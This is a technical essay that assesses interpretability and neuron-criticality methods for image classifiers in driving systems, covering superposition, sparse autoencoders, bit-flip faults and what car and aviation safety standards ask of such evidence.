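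The earlier VGG-19 experiment removed groups of filters with similar weights, so it should have removed some filters along with their backups. In one late layer, removing 25% of the filters did little more damage than removing 10%. That could mean the layer has backups elsewhere, but zeroing weights in a network with batch normalisation can leave a constant signal behind, so the result is hard to interpret.

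Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Testing VGG-16's 8.9 million pairs of filters would take the five weeks estimated earlier, but testing its 12.6 billion groups of three would take 137 years. A sensible shortcut is to test only pairs whose feature maps are strongly correlated, since backups should respond to the same images, but this would miss P and Q, whose outputs are uncorrelated.

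### Units with several meanings

Each unit discussed so far has had one job, even if it shared that job with others. *Polysemantic* units respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard example, from InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Unit 55 of layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The unit's synthetic images show eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, which is evidence against a common feature such as two round shapes side by side.

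The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units. Here is a layer with two units that has to represent three things:

| In the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 1 | 0 |
| Tram | 0 | 1 |
| Stop sign | 1 | 1 |

The next layer can read all three with simple weights and a ReLU:

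$$
\text{sheep}=\max(0,u_1-u_2),\quad \text{tram}=\max(0,u_2-u_1),\quad \text{sign}=\max(0,u_1+u_2-1).
$$

This works as long as the image contains only one of the three. If a sheep stands in front of a tram, both units output 1 and the network classifies the image as a stop sign. Sheep and trams rarely appear together, so this mistake would add almost nothing to the training loss, and the network needs one fewer unit. The mistake would rarely show up in a test set either.

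Both units in this layer are polysemantic. Calling unit 1 "sheep" would miss half of what it does. Ablation results would also be hard to interpret, because fixing unit 1 at 0 makes the network both miss sheep and report stop signs as trams. The stop sign corresponds to a *direction*, which is a particular combination of units, in this case (1, 1), or equal parts of both.

Polysemantic units are easy to find in image networks, but the evidence that superposition causes them is less direct. Olah and colleagues say that polysemantic units "seem to result from" superposition. Bau and colleagues' comparison of single units with random mixtures of units showed that single units are not arbitrary, but it leaves open whether carefully chosen mixtures would match concepts even better. Researchers have responded to polysemantic units by tracing how units get their inputs and by searching for better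 directions in activation space.

### Tracing a curve through the weights

Olah and colleagues define a *circuit* as a set of features and the weights that connect them. Their clearest example is a family of units in InceptionV1's layer mixed3b that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each unit responds to one orientation and gets its main input from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers, through 5×5 filters.

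For an early and a later curve detector with the same orientation, the strong positive weights form an arc. The following weights are invented, but they have the same kind of arrangement:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1&-1&-1&-1\\-1&2&2&2&-1\\2&-1&-1&-1&2\\-1&-1&-1&-1&-1\\-1&-1&-1&-1&-1\end{pmatrix}
$$

Suppose the earlier unit outputs 1 at each short piece of a contour and the later unit has a bias of −5. A contour that follows the five 2s gives 10 − 5 = 5. A straight contour along the second row meets three 2s and two −1s, which gives 6 − 2 − 5 = −1, and the ReLU turns this into 0. The weights show how the unit distinguishes curves from straight lines, which top-activating photographs cannot show.

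Researchers can check an account like this by building the mechanism from scratch. *Curve Circuits* (2021) did so by setting the weights of artificial curve detectors by hand and comparing them with InceptionV1's own. The two sets responded similarly to synthetic curves of many radii and orientations. This is much stronger evidence than a good label, because a wrong account would probably have produced units that respond differently. However, the test covered only synthetic curves, and real photographs also contain texture and clutter.

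The method has other limits. Olah and colleagues acknowledge many smaller weights whose role they do not understand. The 5×5 weights they display also combine two successive convolutions and ignore the ReLU between them. Polysemantic units make the work much harder, because a connection between two units with five meanings each could represent any of 25 relationships. Olah and colleagues also spent thousands of hours studying individual units in one network, and few car makers could repeat that for every new version of a classifier.

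Curve detectors are also a favourable case. The companion article *Curve Detectors* concludes that they are not polysemantic and have no meaningful secondary function. *Zoom In* adds that together they cover all orientations, though later work with sparse autoencoders found gaps in that coverage.

### Learned directions in place of units

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small second network that learns a set of directions from another network's activations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used it on the early layers of InceptionV1. Let **x** be the list of all the units' activations at one position of an image. The autoencoder approximates it as

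$$
\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{b}+\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i ,
$$

where **d**<sub>i</sub> is a direction, *f*<sub>i</sub>(**x**) ≥ 0 is how strongly that direction is active, and **b** is a constant. Training chooses all of these to minimise the average of

$$
\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert .
$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activity so that the autoencoder represents each position with few directions. The coefficient λ balances the two terms. The original network's weights do not change.

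In the layer with the sheep and the tram, a stop sign produces the activations (1, 1). An autoencoder with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) can reconstruct this perfectly as "sheep plus tram", with a penalty of 2λ, or as "stop sign", with a penalty of √2λ ≈ 1.41λ. Minimising the penalty selects "stop sign", so the autoencoder recovers the stop-sign feature, which no single unit represents. A real sheep in front of a real tram produces the same activations, so the autoencoder also describes it as "stop sign".

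Gorton trained on five billion activation lists, using two to eight times as many directions as units. She found directions for curves in orientations that no single unit covered. She also found that an early-layer unit, which earlier researchers could not categorise, contributed to separate directions for brightness gradients, colour contrast and striped patterns. To check her descriptions, she sampled images from ten levels of activation, not just the highest.

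Unit 359 in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into one direction for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. As Gorton increased λ, the mixed direction weakened and the other two grew stronger. She suspected that the mixed direction was a failure of the autoencoder, and the trend supports this. But the trend also means that the list of features depends partly on λ, which the researcher chooses.

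The choice of units to include also matters, because an engineer who ablates one branch or layer could remove only part of a feature. InceptionV1 splits each of its later layers into parallel branches with different filter sizes, and Gorton first trained on a single branch of mixed3b to save computation. When she later trained on all branches together, no feature lay entirely in that branch, and many were spread over several. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) adds examples of features spread across layers.

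Gorton describes her paper as a very early report that gives examples without a systematic test. Her evidence concerns what activates the directions, and she did not remove any to see whether InceptionV1's classifications change. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which deals with vision transformers, sets a higher standard by requiring that people be able to understand an explanation, test it in controlled experiments and use it to change the model's behaviour precisely.

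### Sparse autoencoders in driving models

Motzkus and Bernhard attempted all of this in *Driving the Wrong Way* (July 2026) with two recent driving models, GTRS and iPad. Both models score many candidate trajectories using camera images, the car's speed and acceleration, and a route command. The autoencoder processes a list of numbers for each trajectory just before the scoring. GTRS processes its images with convolutional layers, but this list comes much later, after the model has combined all its inputs. The study therefore provides little evidence about individual convolutional filters.

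The autoencoder keeps only the *k* strongest directions and sets the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty with λ. Motzkus and Bernhard chose 256 directions, of which 64 can be active at once. They recommend an input of about 256 numbers. At that size, the autoencoder has no more directions than the model has units, which leaves little room for separating features in superposition.

They named each direction by looking at heatmaps and the scenes that activated it most. Several directions responded to a car ahead but differed in the distance, type and colour of the car. To find which directions affect which scores, they first used a gradient estimate like that of Molchanov and colleagues, then replaced the top candidates with their mean values and measured the actual change in the scores.

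Some of the findings would be useful to an engineer. The "car ahead" directions had more influence on the predicted collision scores for trajectories that would probably hit the car, which supports the name. One of them also influenced the predicted score for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that the model has learned that cars stop at red lights, and partly relies on the car instead of the light. In iPad, removing the rear camera left the directions' activations unchanged, so the model apparently doesn't use that camera for them.

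Their main intervention was to set three directions in GTRS to zero. The driving score in the table combines measures such as collisions, staying on the road and progress on recorded scenes. A higher score is better.

| Version of GTRS | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.524 |
| With the chosen autoencoder | 0.496 |
| With the chosen autoencoder and three directions set to zero | 0.593 |
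| With a larger autoencoder (1,024 directions, 128 active), nothing set to zero | 0.552 |
| With a smaller autoencoder (128 directions, 32 active), nothing set to zero | 0.418 |

Compared with the version using the unmodified autoencoder, the changed model's score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 0.918 to 0.972, and its score for staying in the drivable area rose from 0.746 to 0.875. Its progress along the route fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so it drives more cautiously.

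The last two rows of the table make this result harder to interpret. Inserting the larger autoencoder without any other change raised the score by 0.028, 40% of the gain that Motzkus and Bernhard's intervention achieved over the original model. Inserting the smaller one lowered the score by 0.106, although its reconstruction captured 98% of the variation in the activations. The score is evidently sensitive to small changes at this point in the model, regardless of what those changes represent. Motzkus and Bernhard report no control that sets three random directions, or three of the model's own units, to zero.

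Motzkus and Bernhard also chose the three directions for their effects. One had a negative influence on several predicted scores, and the other two were closely correlated with it and also influential. They do not name a concept for any of the three. Removing selected components can therefore change driving behaviour, possibly for the better, but the experiment does not show that understanding a concept led to any improvement. They concede that fully understanding the concepts and how they interact remains largely an open problem.

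### When a direction is the better component

Suppose an autoencoder finds a "stop sign" direction in a classifier, and one of the classifier's own units also responds to stop signs. To test which better describes how the network works, an engineer can first use each description to predict activations on new images, including weak and moderate activations. The direction should do better over the whole range, since a polysemantic unit will also respond to images unrelated to stop signs.

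She would then remove each component and compare the damage. To remove a direction, she subtracts its contribution from the original activations:

$$
\mathbf{x}\leftarrow\mathbf{x}-f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i .
$$

This leaves everything else in **x** untouched, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so it avoids the loss that Motzkus and Bernhard saw when they inserted their own autoencoder. In the sheep and tram example, removing the direction (1, 1) turns a stop sign's activations into (0, 0) and leaves those of a lone sheep or tram unchanged. Removing unit 1 damages the activations of both sheep and stop signs. If real directions behave like this, removing the direction should reduce accuracy more on stop signs than removing the unit does, and less on other classes. That result would support a version of Leavitt and Morcos's rival prediction about selective mixtures.

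An autoencoder with eight times as many directions as units has more chances of a lucky match, so the engineer has to choose both components in the comparison on one set of images and test them on another. She should also remove random directions, scaled to change the activations by the same amount, and retrain the autoencoder with a different random start and a different λ. A direction that disappears on retraining is a poor basis for an explanation, even if removing it harms the classifier's performance.

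If the unit does as well as the direction in these tests, she should cite the unit, because the direction comes from a second trained network that an assessor would also have to examine.

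## Neuron criticality as a safety measure

Safety engineers ask what would happen if each component failed on its own. Koopman (2014), in *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure*, defines a *single point of failure* as a component whose failure alone can make the system unsafe, such as the engine of a single-engine airplane. A twin-engine airliner can still land after losing one engine, but if both engines get their fuel from the same pump, that pump is a single point of failure. NASA requires its space systems to survive at least one failure without a catastrophe.

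*Neural Criticality* (Diviš and Hrúz, 2021) applies the idea of software criticality analysis to the filters of an image classifier. In software criticality analysis, car engineers trace signals back from the actuator to the sensor and look for modules whose failure alone could have fatal consequences. Diviš and Hrúz remove one filter at a time and score how much its removal endangers the correct classification.

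### Is a filter a component?

Two engines are separate machines, so one can keep running when the other fails, but the filters of a network usually share a processor, a memory and a power supply. Koopman argues that any two functions on the same piece of silicon can fail together, so safety engineers should treat the whole chip as a single point of failure. He cites a Siemens study of electronic throttles, in which two redundant signals passed through the same converter.

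A network without any critical filters would still fail if its chip failed. A car may also be safe even though its classifier has critical filters, if an independent system such as radar catches the error. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, the car-safety standard of that name counts a fault as single-point only if no safety mechanism covers it and it leads directly to the violation of a safety goal. A filter's criticality depends only on the classifier, so it is not enough to determine whether the filter is a single point of failure for the car.

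Koopman also warns about failures that nobody notices until a second one follows. If an airliner loses an engine, the crew has to know at once so they can land before the other fails. Backup units in a network have the same problem. If one of the two stop-sign units in the earlier example failed, the other would compensate and nobody would notice.

### The score, case by case

Let *p* be the intact network's confidence in the correct class and *p*′ its confidence in that class after the removal. Let *q*′ be the highest confidence in any other class after the removal, and τ a threshold below which a loss of confidence doesn't count. The score for one filter on one image is then

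$$
\text{criticality}=\begin{cases}
2 & \text{if } q'\ge p' \text{ and } q'\ge 0.5\\[2pt]
\dfrac{1}{1-q'} & \text{if } q'\ge p' \text{ and } q'<0.5\\[6pt]
p-p' & \text{if } p-p'\ge\tau\\[2pt]
0 & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

If τ is 0, a separate rule also gives *p* − *p*′ when the confidence rises, which makes the score negative. Diviš and Hrúz call such a filter *anti-critical* for that class, and note that it may still be critical for another. Here are four possible outcomes for an image that starts with a confidence of 0.92, with τ = 0:

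| Confidence in the correct class after removal | Highest confidence in another class | Criticality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.92 − 0.85 = 0.07 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 1/(1 − 0.45) = 1.82 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.92 − 0.95 = −0.03 |

The order of the cases matters because they overlap. In the second row the class changes, but the confidence also falls by 0.62. Diviš and Hrúz list the rule for falling confidence first, and applying their rules in that order gives 0.62 instead of 1.82. With τ = 0, no class change could then score above 1, but they report scores above 1 and interpret them as misclassifications. The class-change rules must therefore take precedence, as in the formula above.

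In that order, a class change always scores above 1, and a loss of confidence alone always scores below 1. The cap of 2 prevents extreme values. Without it, a rival class at 0.99 would score 100.

Averaging over images can hide the difference between changing the class and only lowering the confidence. A filter whose ablation causes confident misclassifications on 3 of 150 images, and has no effect on the rest, averages 3 × 2/150 = 0.04. A filter whose ablation lowers the confidence by 0.04 on every image, but never changes the class, has the same average. An engineer would worry much more about the first filter, so she should report the number of class changes next to the average.

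The score also treats all wrong classes alike. If the network is confident enough, mistaking a limit of 50 for 60 scores 2, and so does mistaking it for 120.

### Four networks and two classes

Diviš and Hrúz tested four networks trained on ImageNet: VGG16, ResNet50V2 (a revised ResNet-50), and two more efficient designs, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0. They took 150 images each of street signs and mountain bikes, all with confidence above 0.8 in the correct class, and removed every filter in turn. The table shows their results for mountain bikes.

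| Network | Plotted scale for the average criticality of a layer reaches | Location of the 20 most critical filters |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.05 | all five blocks |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.10 | 12 in the projection on the first shortcut, 8 elsewhere |
| MobileNetV2 | 1.0 | all in projection layers, 18 of them in the first four blocks |
| EfficientNetB0 | 1.2 | all in projection layers, 19 of them in the first three stages |

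Removing a single filter could change the predicted class in MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, but rarely mattered in the other two networks. For street signs, the early layers became considerably more critical, which Diviš and Hrúz attribute to the simple features of signs.

In MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, a projection layer at the end of each block uses 1×1 filters to condense the block's many feature maps into a few. The projection layer on a ResNet shortcut has a different job. The Diviš and Hrúz conference poster plots in full one of MobileNetV2's projection layers, which has only 24 filters.

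The number of filters seems to explain the high criticality better than the projection layers, which Diviš and Hrúz blame. In one caption they attribute ResNet50V2's stability to a lack of such layers, but that cannot be quite right, because most of ResNet50V2's own top 20 lie in a projection. If each filter in a layer carried an equal share of the information, removing one of the 256 in ResNet50V2's first projection would lose 0.4%, compared with 4% for one of 24.

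The way filters were removed may also have raised some criticality scores. Diviš and Hrúz set a filter's weights to zero, which can leave a constant output after batch normalisation. In MobileNetV2, the projection layers are not followed by a ReLU, which would set a negative constant to zero. Overwriting the feature map with zeros would show how much of the criticality remains without this constant.

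### Testing the ranking

To show that the ranking is reliable, Diviš and Hrúz masked the most critical filters again, apparently one at a time, and measured accuracy. In MobileNetV2, accuracy was low when the top-ranked filters were masked and rose to about 80% around the 50th filter. In VGG16 and ResNet50V2, accuracy stayed high even for the top 20.

But they appear to have tested the ranking on the same images they used to produce it, which makes the test nearly circular. Every image started with a confidence above 0.8, so the intact network classified all of them correctly. The accuracy without a filter is therefore the share of images whose class does not change, and the score already includes those changes. If masking a filter changes the class on 60 of 150 images, the accuracy without it is 60%, and those 60 images contribute at least 0.4 to the filter's average score. An independent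 test would mask the filters on new images, as Bau and colleagues did with the units for ski resorts.

Diviš and Hrúz chose images classified with high confidence so that the filters would respond strongly. This is reasonable for finding out what a filter contributes, but such images are also hard to misclassify. With the correct class at 0.92 and a rival at 0.05, the gap between their scores before the softmax is ln(0.92/0.05) ≈ 2.9. For a small or badly lit sign at 0.45, with a rival at 0.40, the gap is only about 0.12. Ablating a filter may leave the class unchanged in the first case but could easily change it in the second, so the experiment probably underestimates how many filters can change a class on difficult images.

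ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so at least 100 of the 150 must have come from elsewhere, possibly from the training images. Testing two of the 1,000 classes also cannot show that a filter is not critical, because ablation often harms one class without affecting the others.

Diviš and Hrúz set τ to 0 for the experiment and leave its practical value to a hazard and risk assessment, but they do not explain how to derive it. Equal falls in confidence can affect safety differently. If the car's planner ignores signs with confidence below 0.5, a fall from 0.92 to 0.85 is harmless, but a fall from 0.52 to 0.45 causes the planner to ignore the sign.

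Diviš and Hrúz also tested whether adversarial attacks work through the critical filters. They generated adversarial images in up to 20 rounds and then masked the critical filters, which generally did not restore the correct class. Masking some projection filters in MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 did raise accuracy, and they suggest masking a selection of these on an occasional frame to detect an attack. Such an alarm would need a low false-positive rate, which is doubtful for filters whose removal also changes the class on normal images. An engineer would also have to confirm the improvement on new attacks.

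### Object detectors and an interactive tool

A car has to find and locate several objects in each image, not just classify the image, so a criticality score for detectors has to cover missed objects, false detections and misplaced boxes. If a 100-pixel-wide box that fits an object exactly shifts sideways by 50 pixels, its overlap with the object's true box (intersection over union) falls to 50/150, or 33%. Under the common rule that a correct detection needs an overlap of at least 50%, the shifted box counts as both a missed object and a false alarm, even though its class is still correct.

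Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz (2022) extended the method to several object detectors in *Neural Criticality Metric for Object Detection Deep Neural Networks*. They collected statistics for each neuron on the validation images of COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. Removing a single neuron could significantly improve or worsen how precisely a detector classified and located objects. They then examined how stable the networks were without their most critical neurons, as in 2021. If they used the same images for both steps, the stability results are again weak evidence for the neuron statistics. The improvements from removing neurons also need to be checked on new images.

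Diviš worked at the German company ARRK Engineering, which built an interactive program around the method. *Convolutional Neural Networks* (Butcher, May 2021) reported on it, largely in the company's own words. ARRK Engineering's *Artificial intelligence in the automotive industry* describes a program that displays each layer's feature maps and lets users strengthen, weaken or switch off individual neurons and immediately see the effect on the output. They can also add noise to the image or mask parts of it. The company claims that the program runs at a stable rate of about five frames per second on webcam video while showing 90% of all feature maps, roughly 10,000 pictures.

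A tool like this should help users form hypotheses. If switching off one unit makes a sign vanish from the output, the user knows what to test next. A systematic search by hand would be too slow, because trying 10,000 units on a single frame at five per second would take over half an hour. ARRK Engineering goes further, claiming that its software "enables standardized validation" and supports reliable statements about how important or harmful single neurons are. Neither the announcement nor Butcher's article tests these claims, for example by describing a fault that engineers found with the tool and would otherwise have missed.

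### Would a real fault zero a filter?

Diviš and Hrúz model a failure by zeroing all of a filter's weights. They did not investigate other errors because there were too many combinations. Hardware engineers usually study the *bit flip*, in which a single bit in memory changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* that cosmic radiation and low-voltage operation can cause bit flips in driver-assistance systems, where the weights are held in working memory while the network runs.

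The common 32-bit format for weights has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two) and 23 for the fraction. A single flip can do very different things to a weight of 0.5:

| Bit that flips | New weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 0.00000000000000000003 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 170 million million million million million million |

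The fourth row shows that one flip can practically erase a weight, but erasing all 576 weights of a 3×3 filter over 64 maps would take hundreds of precisely placed flips. The last row shows the greater danger. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026), which tests a commercial accelerator with electromagnetic pulses, cites simulations in which flips in the high exponent bits did disproportionate damage. It also cites work in which single flips in the most significant bits could reduce a network to nearly random output.

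The number format limits how much a single bit flip can change a weight. If a chip stores weights as 8-bit integers in steps of 0.01, it stores 0.5 as 50, and the worst flip changes this to −78, or −0.78.

The effect of a flip also depends on the weight's original value. In a 32-bit weight of 2, flipping the highest exponent bit gives 0 instead of an enormous number. *TreeFI* (2026) uses this dependence to make fault tests more efficient. ResNet-50's 25.6 million weights have 819 million bits, and flipping each one in turn would take about 22 days for one image at the speed quoted earlier. Engineers therefore test a random sample. For each layer and bit position, *TreeFI* groups values into ranges in which a flip has similar effects, so that the sample can account for these differences. The evaluation began with two convolutional networks trained on the small images of CIFAR-10.

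Zeroing a filter can be harmless even when a bit flip in it would be dangerous. In the road-sign example, "limit 50" scores 9 and "limit 80" scores 6. Suppose the network also has a unit that outputs 0 on this sign and has a weight of 1 towards "limit 80". Zeroing it changes nothing, so its criticality is 0. But if a bit flip makes it output 4, the score for "limit 80" rises to 10 and the network classifies the sign as "limit 80" with 70% confidence. Diviš and Hrúz's formula would give that fault a criticality of 2.

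A filter's criticality, measured by zeroing it, is a poor guide to the effect of memory faults until someone shows that zeroing and memory faults rank filters in a similar order. An engineer could test this by flipping random bits in the 50 most critical filters and in 50 random filters from the same layers, then comparing how often the predicted class changes.

Zeroing would be a better model for hardware that can lose a whole unit, for example when its circuit is disconnected. *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation The NeuroComp Project* (2025) studies this kind of failure and argues that dropout at a rate of 50% lets a network keep working with up to about 15% to 20% of a layer's neurons disconnected. Its short justification does not derive these percentages. The percentages also could not apply to every choice of neurons, since Ghorbani and Zou destroyed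 the performance of a network trained with dropout by removing its thirty most valuable filters.

### From corrupted weights to driving errors

Randomly sampling faults estimates how often a typical fault does harm, but it may miss the rare faults that do the most harm. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues search for these directly in networks for a production driver-assistance system. Their method looks for the weight bits whose corruption most changes the car's behaviour, for example by causing unintended steering or acceleration. It also chooses when to corrupt them, because a sudden swerve may be harmless on an empty road but cause a crash beside a truck. They found 29.56 times as many hazardous faults as the best competing method.

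That figure measures how well the search finds dangerous faults. It does not give the chance of one occurring, since radiation does not selectively hit the worst bit at the worst moment. But because they measure steering and acceleration, their results are much closer to a hazard than a loss of confidence in a photograph of a mountain bike is.

The choice of damage measure also matters for object detectors. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) found that average precision, the usual score for detectors, gives misleading estimates of vulnerability to bit flips. Average precision pools detections across all the images, so it does not show how many images a fault affected. The paper proposes measuring the damage for each image, along with the area that false and missed detections cover. A missed region directly in front of the car could then count for more than scattered errors at the edges.

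### Protecting the critical filters

Diviš and Hrúz suggest several protections. A car could keep two copies of the critical weights in memory and compare them, or check the outputs of critical filters for plausibility. Developers could also fine-tune the network with its critical filters sometimes switched off, so that it depends on them less.

The first two measures need fewer resources when critical filters are concentrated in a small part of the network. The projection layers in MobileNetV2's first four blocks contain 18 of its 20 most critical filters but only 10,880 weights, about 0.3% of the network's total. A second copy of these weights would take about 44 kilobytes. If the two copies differed, the car would need a third copy or a trusted backup to correct the error, because the comparison doesn't show which copy is wrong. Comparing copies also cannot detect a mistake in the calculation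 itself.

*Selective duplication* computes the most vulnerable feature maps twice to detect calculation errors. *HarDNN* (2020) injected errors into several convolutional networks and found that, on average, 30% of the feature maps accounted for 76% of the corrupted outputs. If all maps took equally long to compute, duplicating those 30% would add 30% to the computing time and could expose about three quarters of the harmful errors, while duplicating every map would add 100%. *HarDNN* supports protecting selected filters better than the criticality ranking does, because it chose the maps by injecting the kind of error that the protection is meant to catch.

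If both calculations run on the same chip, a chip failure disables both. Duplicating filters therefore protects against small, temporary errors, but Koopman's demand for a second, independent device still applies.

### Critical units and critical objects

In research on automated driving, "criticality" often refers to objects in the scene rather than units in the network. An object is critical if failing to detect it could lead to a dangerous driving decision. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022) calculate criticality from an object's distance, orientation and speed relative to the car. They compared nine detectors on nuScenes, a collection of recorded driving scenes, and found that in several settings the detectors with the best ordinary scores were not the best choice for safety.

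*Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) reviews criticality measures and tests them on DeepAccident, a dataset of safety-critical scenarios. Combining several measures and rating criticality in both directions improved the accuracy of sorting objects into critical and non-critical by up to 100%. This is a relative, best-case figure, so it could mean a rise from 30% to 60% or from 45% to 90%.

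Unit criticality ignores the consequences of a mistake. An engineer could correct this by weighting each missed object by its own criticality. Suppose that removing unit X makes a detector miss ten parked cars across the road, while removing unit Y makes it miss two pedestrians about to step off the kerb. X is five times as critical as Y if every missed object counts equally. If each parked car counts 0.05 and each pedestrian counts 1, X scores 0.5 and Y scores 2.

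## What this evidence can support in a safety case

A safety case has to convince an assessor that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use. ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in a car's electronics, requires one. Zhang and Li summarise its definition as an argument that the safety requirements are complete and that evidence from development satisfies them. An engineer who cites heatmaps, feature visualisations or ablations as evidence that a sign classifier is safe relies on four premises:

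1. The method shows what the network uses.
2. What the network uses on the tested images, it also uses on the road.
3. An engineer can tell a bad reason from a good one.
4. Correcting a bad reason lowers the risk.

The argument needs all four. An accurate heatmap does not support it if the engineer misreads the map or if the network relies on different features in rain.

### What the car standards ask

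A network that recognises stop signs by the pole beneath them computes what it was trained to compute, so this weakness is not a malfunction. It falls under ISO 21448, which covers functions that work as built but are not good enough.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI. Under it, each project makes its own assurance argument. It sets no detailed requirements for products or processes because uses differ too much and the technology changes too fast. ISO says the document does not go into specific methods such as deep neural networks, and already lists it for revision.

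Explanation methods appear in an annex on design and development measures. The contents list of ISO's draft has entries for verifying feature selection, attention or saliency maps (heatmaps), and interpretable latent features. The annex is informative, meaning that it only offers guidance, so a car maker may use heatmaps but does not have to.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the process for a stop-sign detector. The detector must find stop signs in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres, and place them within 1.2 metres of their true position. It may report a nonexistent sign in at most about 1% of frames. The evidence comes from checks on the data, tests on images collected by people outside the development team, and a tool that combines testing with formal verification. His text has no step for heatmaps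 or unit ablation.

Hawkins's figures also show how hard it is to cover every condition. The detector must cope with four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscured signs and damage. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and the data should represent every viable one. The collection has about 52,000 images across 43 classes of sign, an average of about 1,200 per class. Many classes would therefore have too few images for even one per combination, unless a large share of the combinations were not viable. Hawkins fills gaps with synthetic rain, fog and glare.

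The 95% requirement also doesn't distinguish between missing scattered frames and missing whole signs. At 50 km/h, a car takes 5.8 seconds to cover 80 metres, or about 170 frames at 30 frames per second. A detector that misses 5% of frames at random loses about nine of them and still detects every sign. Another detector might miss every twentieth sign completely, for example because those signs hang on a wall instead of a pole. Both meet the requirement, but a car using the second will run stop signs. An engineer who knows what the detector depends on has a better chance of noticing the difference before it causes an accident.

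ISO/PAS 8800 allows engineers to use that knowledge. Hawkins reports that verification must also give confidence in the absence of unintended functionality, and that engineers may derive test cases by "error guessing based on knowledge or experience". A heatmap that marks the pole is a good basis for such a guess. The engineer could decide that the detector must still find 95% of the signs without the pole, then test it on 500 photographs from which she has removed the pole. The safety case would cite the test result, so it would matter little whether the heatmap was faithful. A misleading heatmap would only have led her to run an extra test.

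### What aviation guidance asks

In a concept paper of March 2024, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, asks applicants to list the people besides end users who need explanations, such as engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. Applicants should then state what each group needs and document the methods that meet those needs. The explanations should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the system has no unintended behaviours.

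The paper lists filter visualisations, generative methods and maximally activating inputs as ways to explain a convolutional network as a whole. For single outputs, it lists local approximation, activation visualisations and saliency maps. It presents these as illustrative examples and sets no pass mark for any of them. For the methods themselves, it refers to *CoDANN II*, a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean.

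EASA also puts explanation after *learning assurance*, its term for the process that gives confidence in a trained model's performance and intended behaviour. It considers explanation impractical without that confidence. But it concedes that learning assurance may not make the inside of a neural network transparent enough, so it sets separate objectives for explanation.

One objective requires recordings that let investigators reconstruct a system's inputs and outputs before an accident. With the recorded images and the same weights, an investigator could rerun the network and switch off units to see which ones the wrong output depended on. This use of ablation doesn't need the second premise, because the tested image is the one from the accident.

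The guidance is still changing. EASA (2026) lists a proposed third issue of the concept paper, from June 2026, and says that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. It also proposes that an AI-based tool should need qualification to match the risk if a safety-related activity relies on its output without independent verification. By that logic, a program that uses a language model to name units would need qualification before its labels could enter a safety case unchecked.

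### The EU AI Act and road vehicles

The start dates for the EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems have moved. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety law.

The Act does not directly bind road vehicles, because Article 2 exempts products under vehicle type-approval law from nearly all of it. Articles 107 and 109 require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. A sign classifier in a car would therefore not fall directly under the Act, but a traffic-control system that relies on roadside cameras could, because safety components in road traffic management are on the list of high-risk uses.

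Aviation has a similar arrangement under Article 108. EASA has responded with a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which suggests what car makers might expect. The requirements themselves are that a system be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and they do not include an account of what single units do.

### Evidence that the network uses the same cues on the road

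Ablation supports the first premise most directly because it measures an effect on the output, although part of that effect may come from the value used to replace the neuron's activation. Heatmaps give less support because some hardly change when researchers randomise the network's weights.

Leavitt and Morcos describe another weakness of many heatmap methods. A change to the input that doesn't affect the network's predictions shouldn't affect the heatmap, but with these methods it can. Suppose a network computes 2*x* from a single pixel. For a pixel value of 3, the score and gradient × input are both 6. If the camera then records every value 10 higher and a bias of −20 compensates, the score for the same scene is still 6, but gradient × input is 2 × 13 = 26.

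They also want any two networks that give the same outputs across a dataset to receive the same heatmaps. This would be a mistake for safety work, because engineers look inside a network precisely to find differences that its outputs on the dataset don't show. One network might recognise stop signs by their lettering and another by their poles. Both could be right on every test image, but they would differ on a stop sign without a pole.

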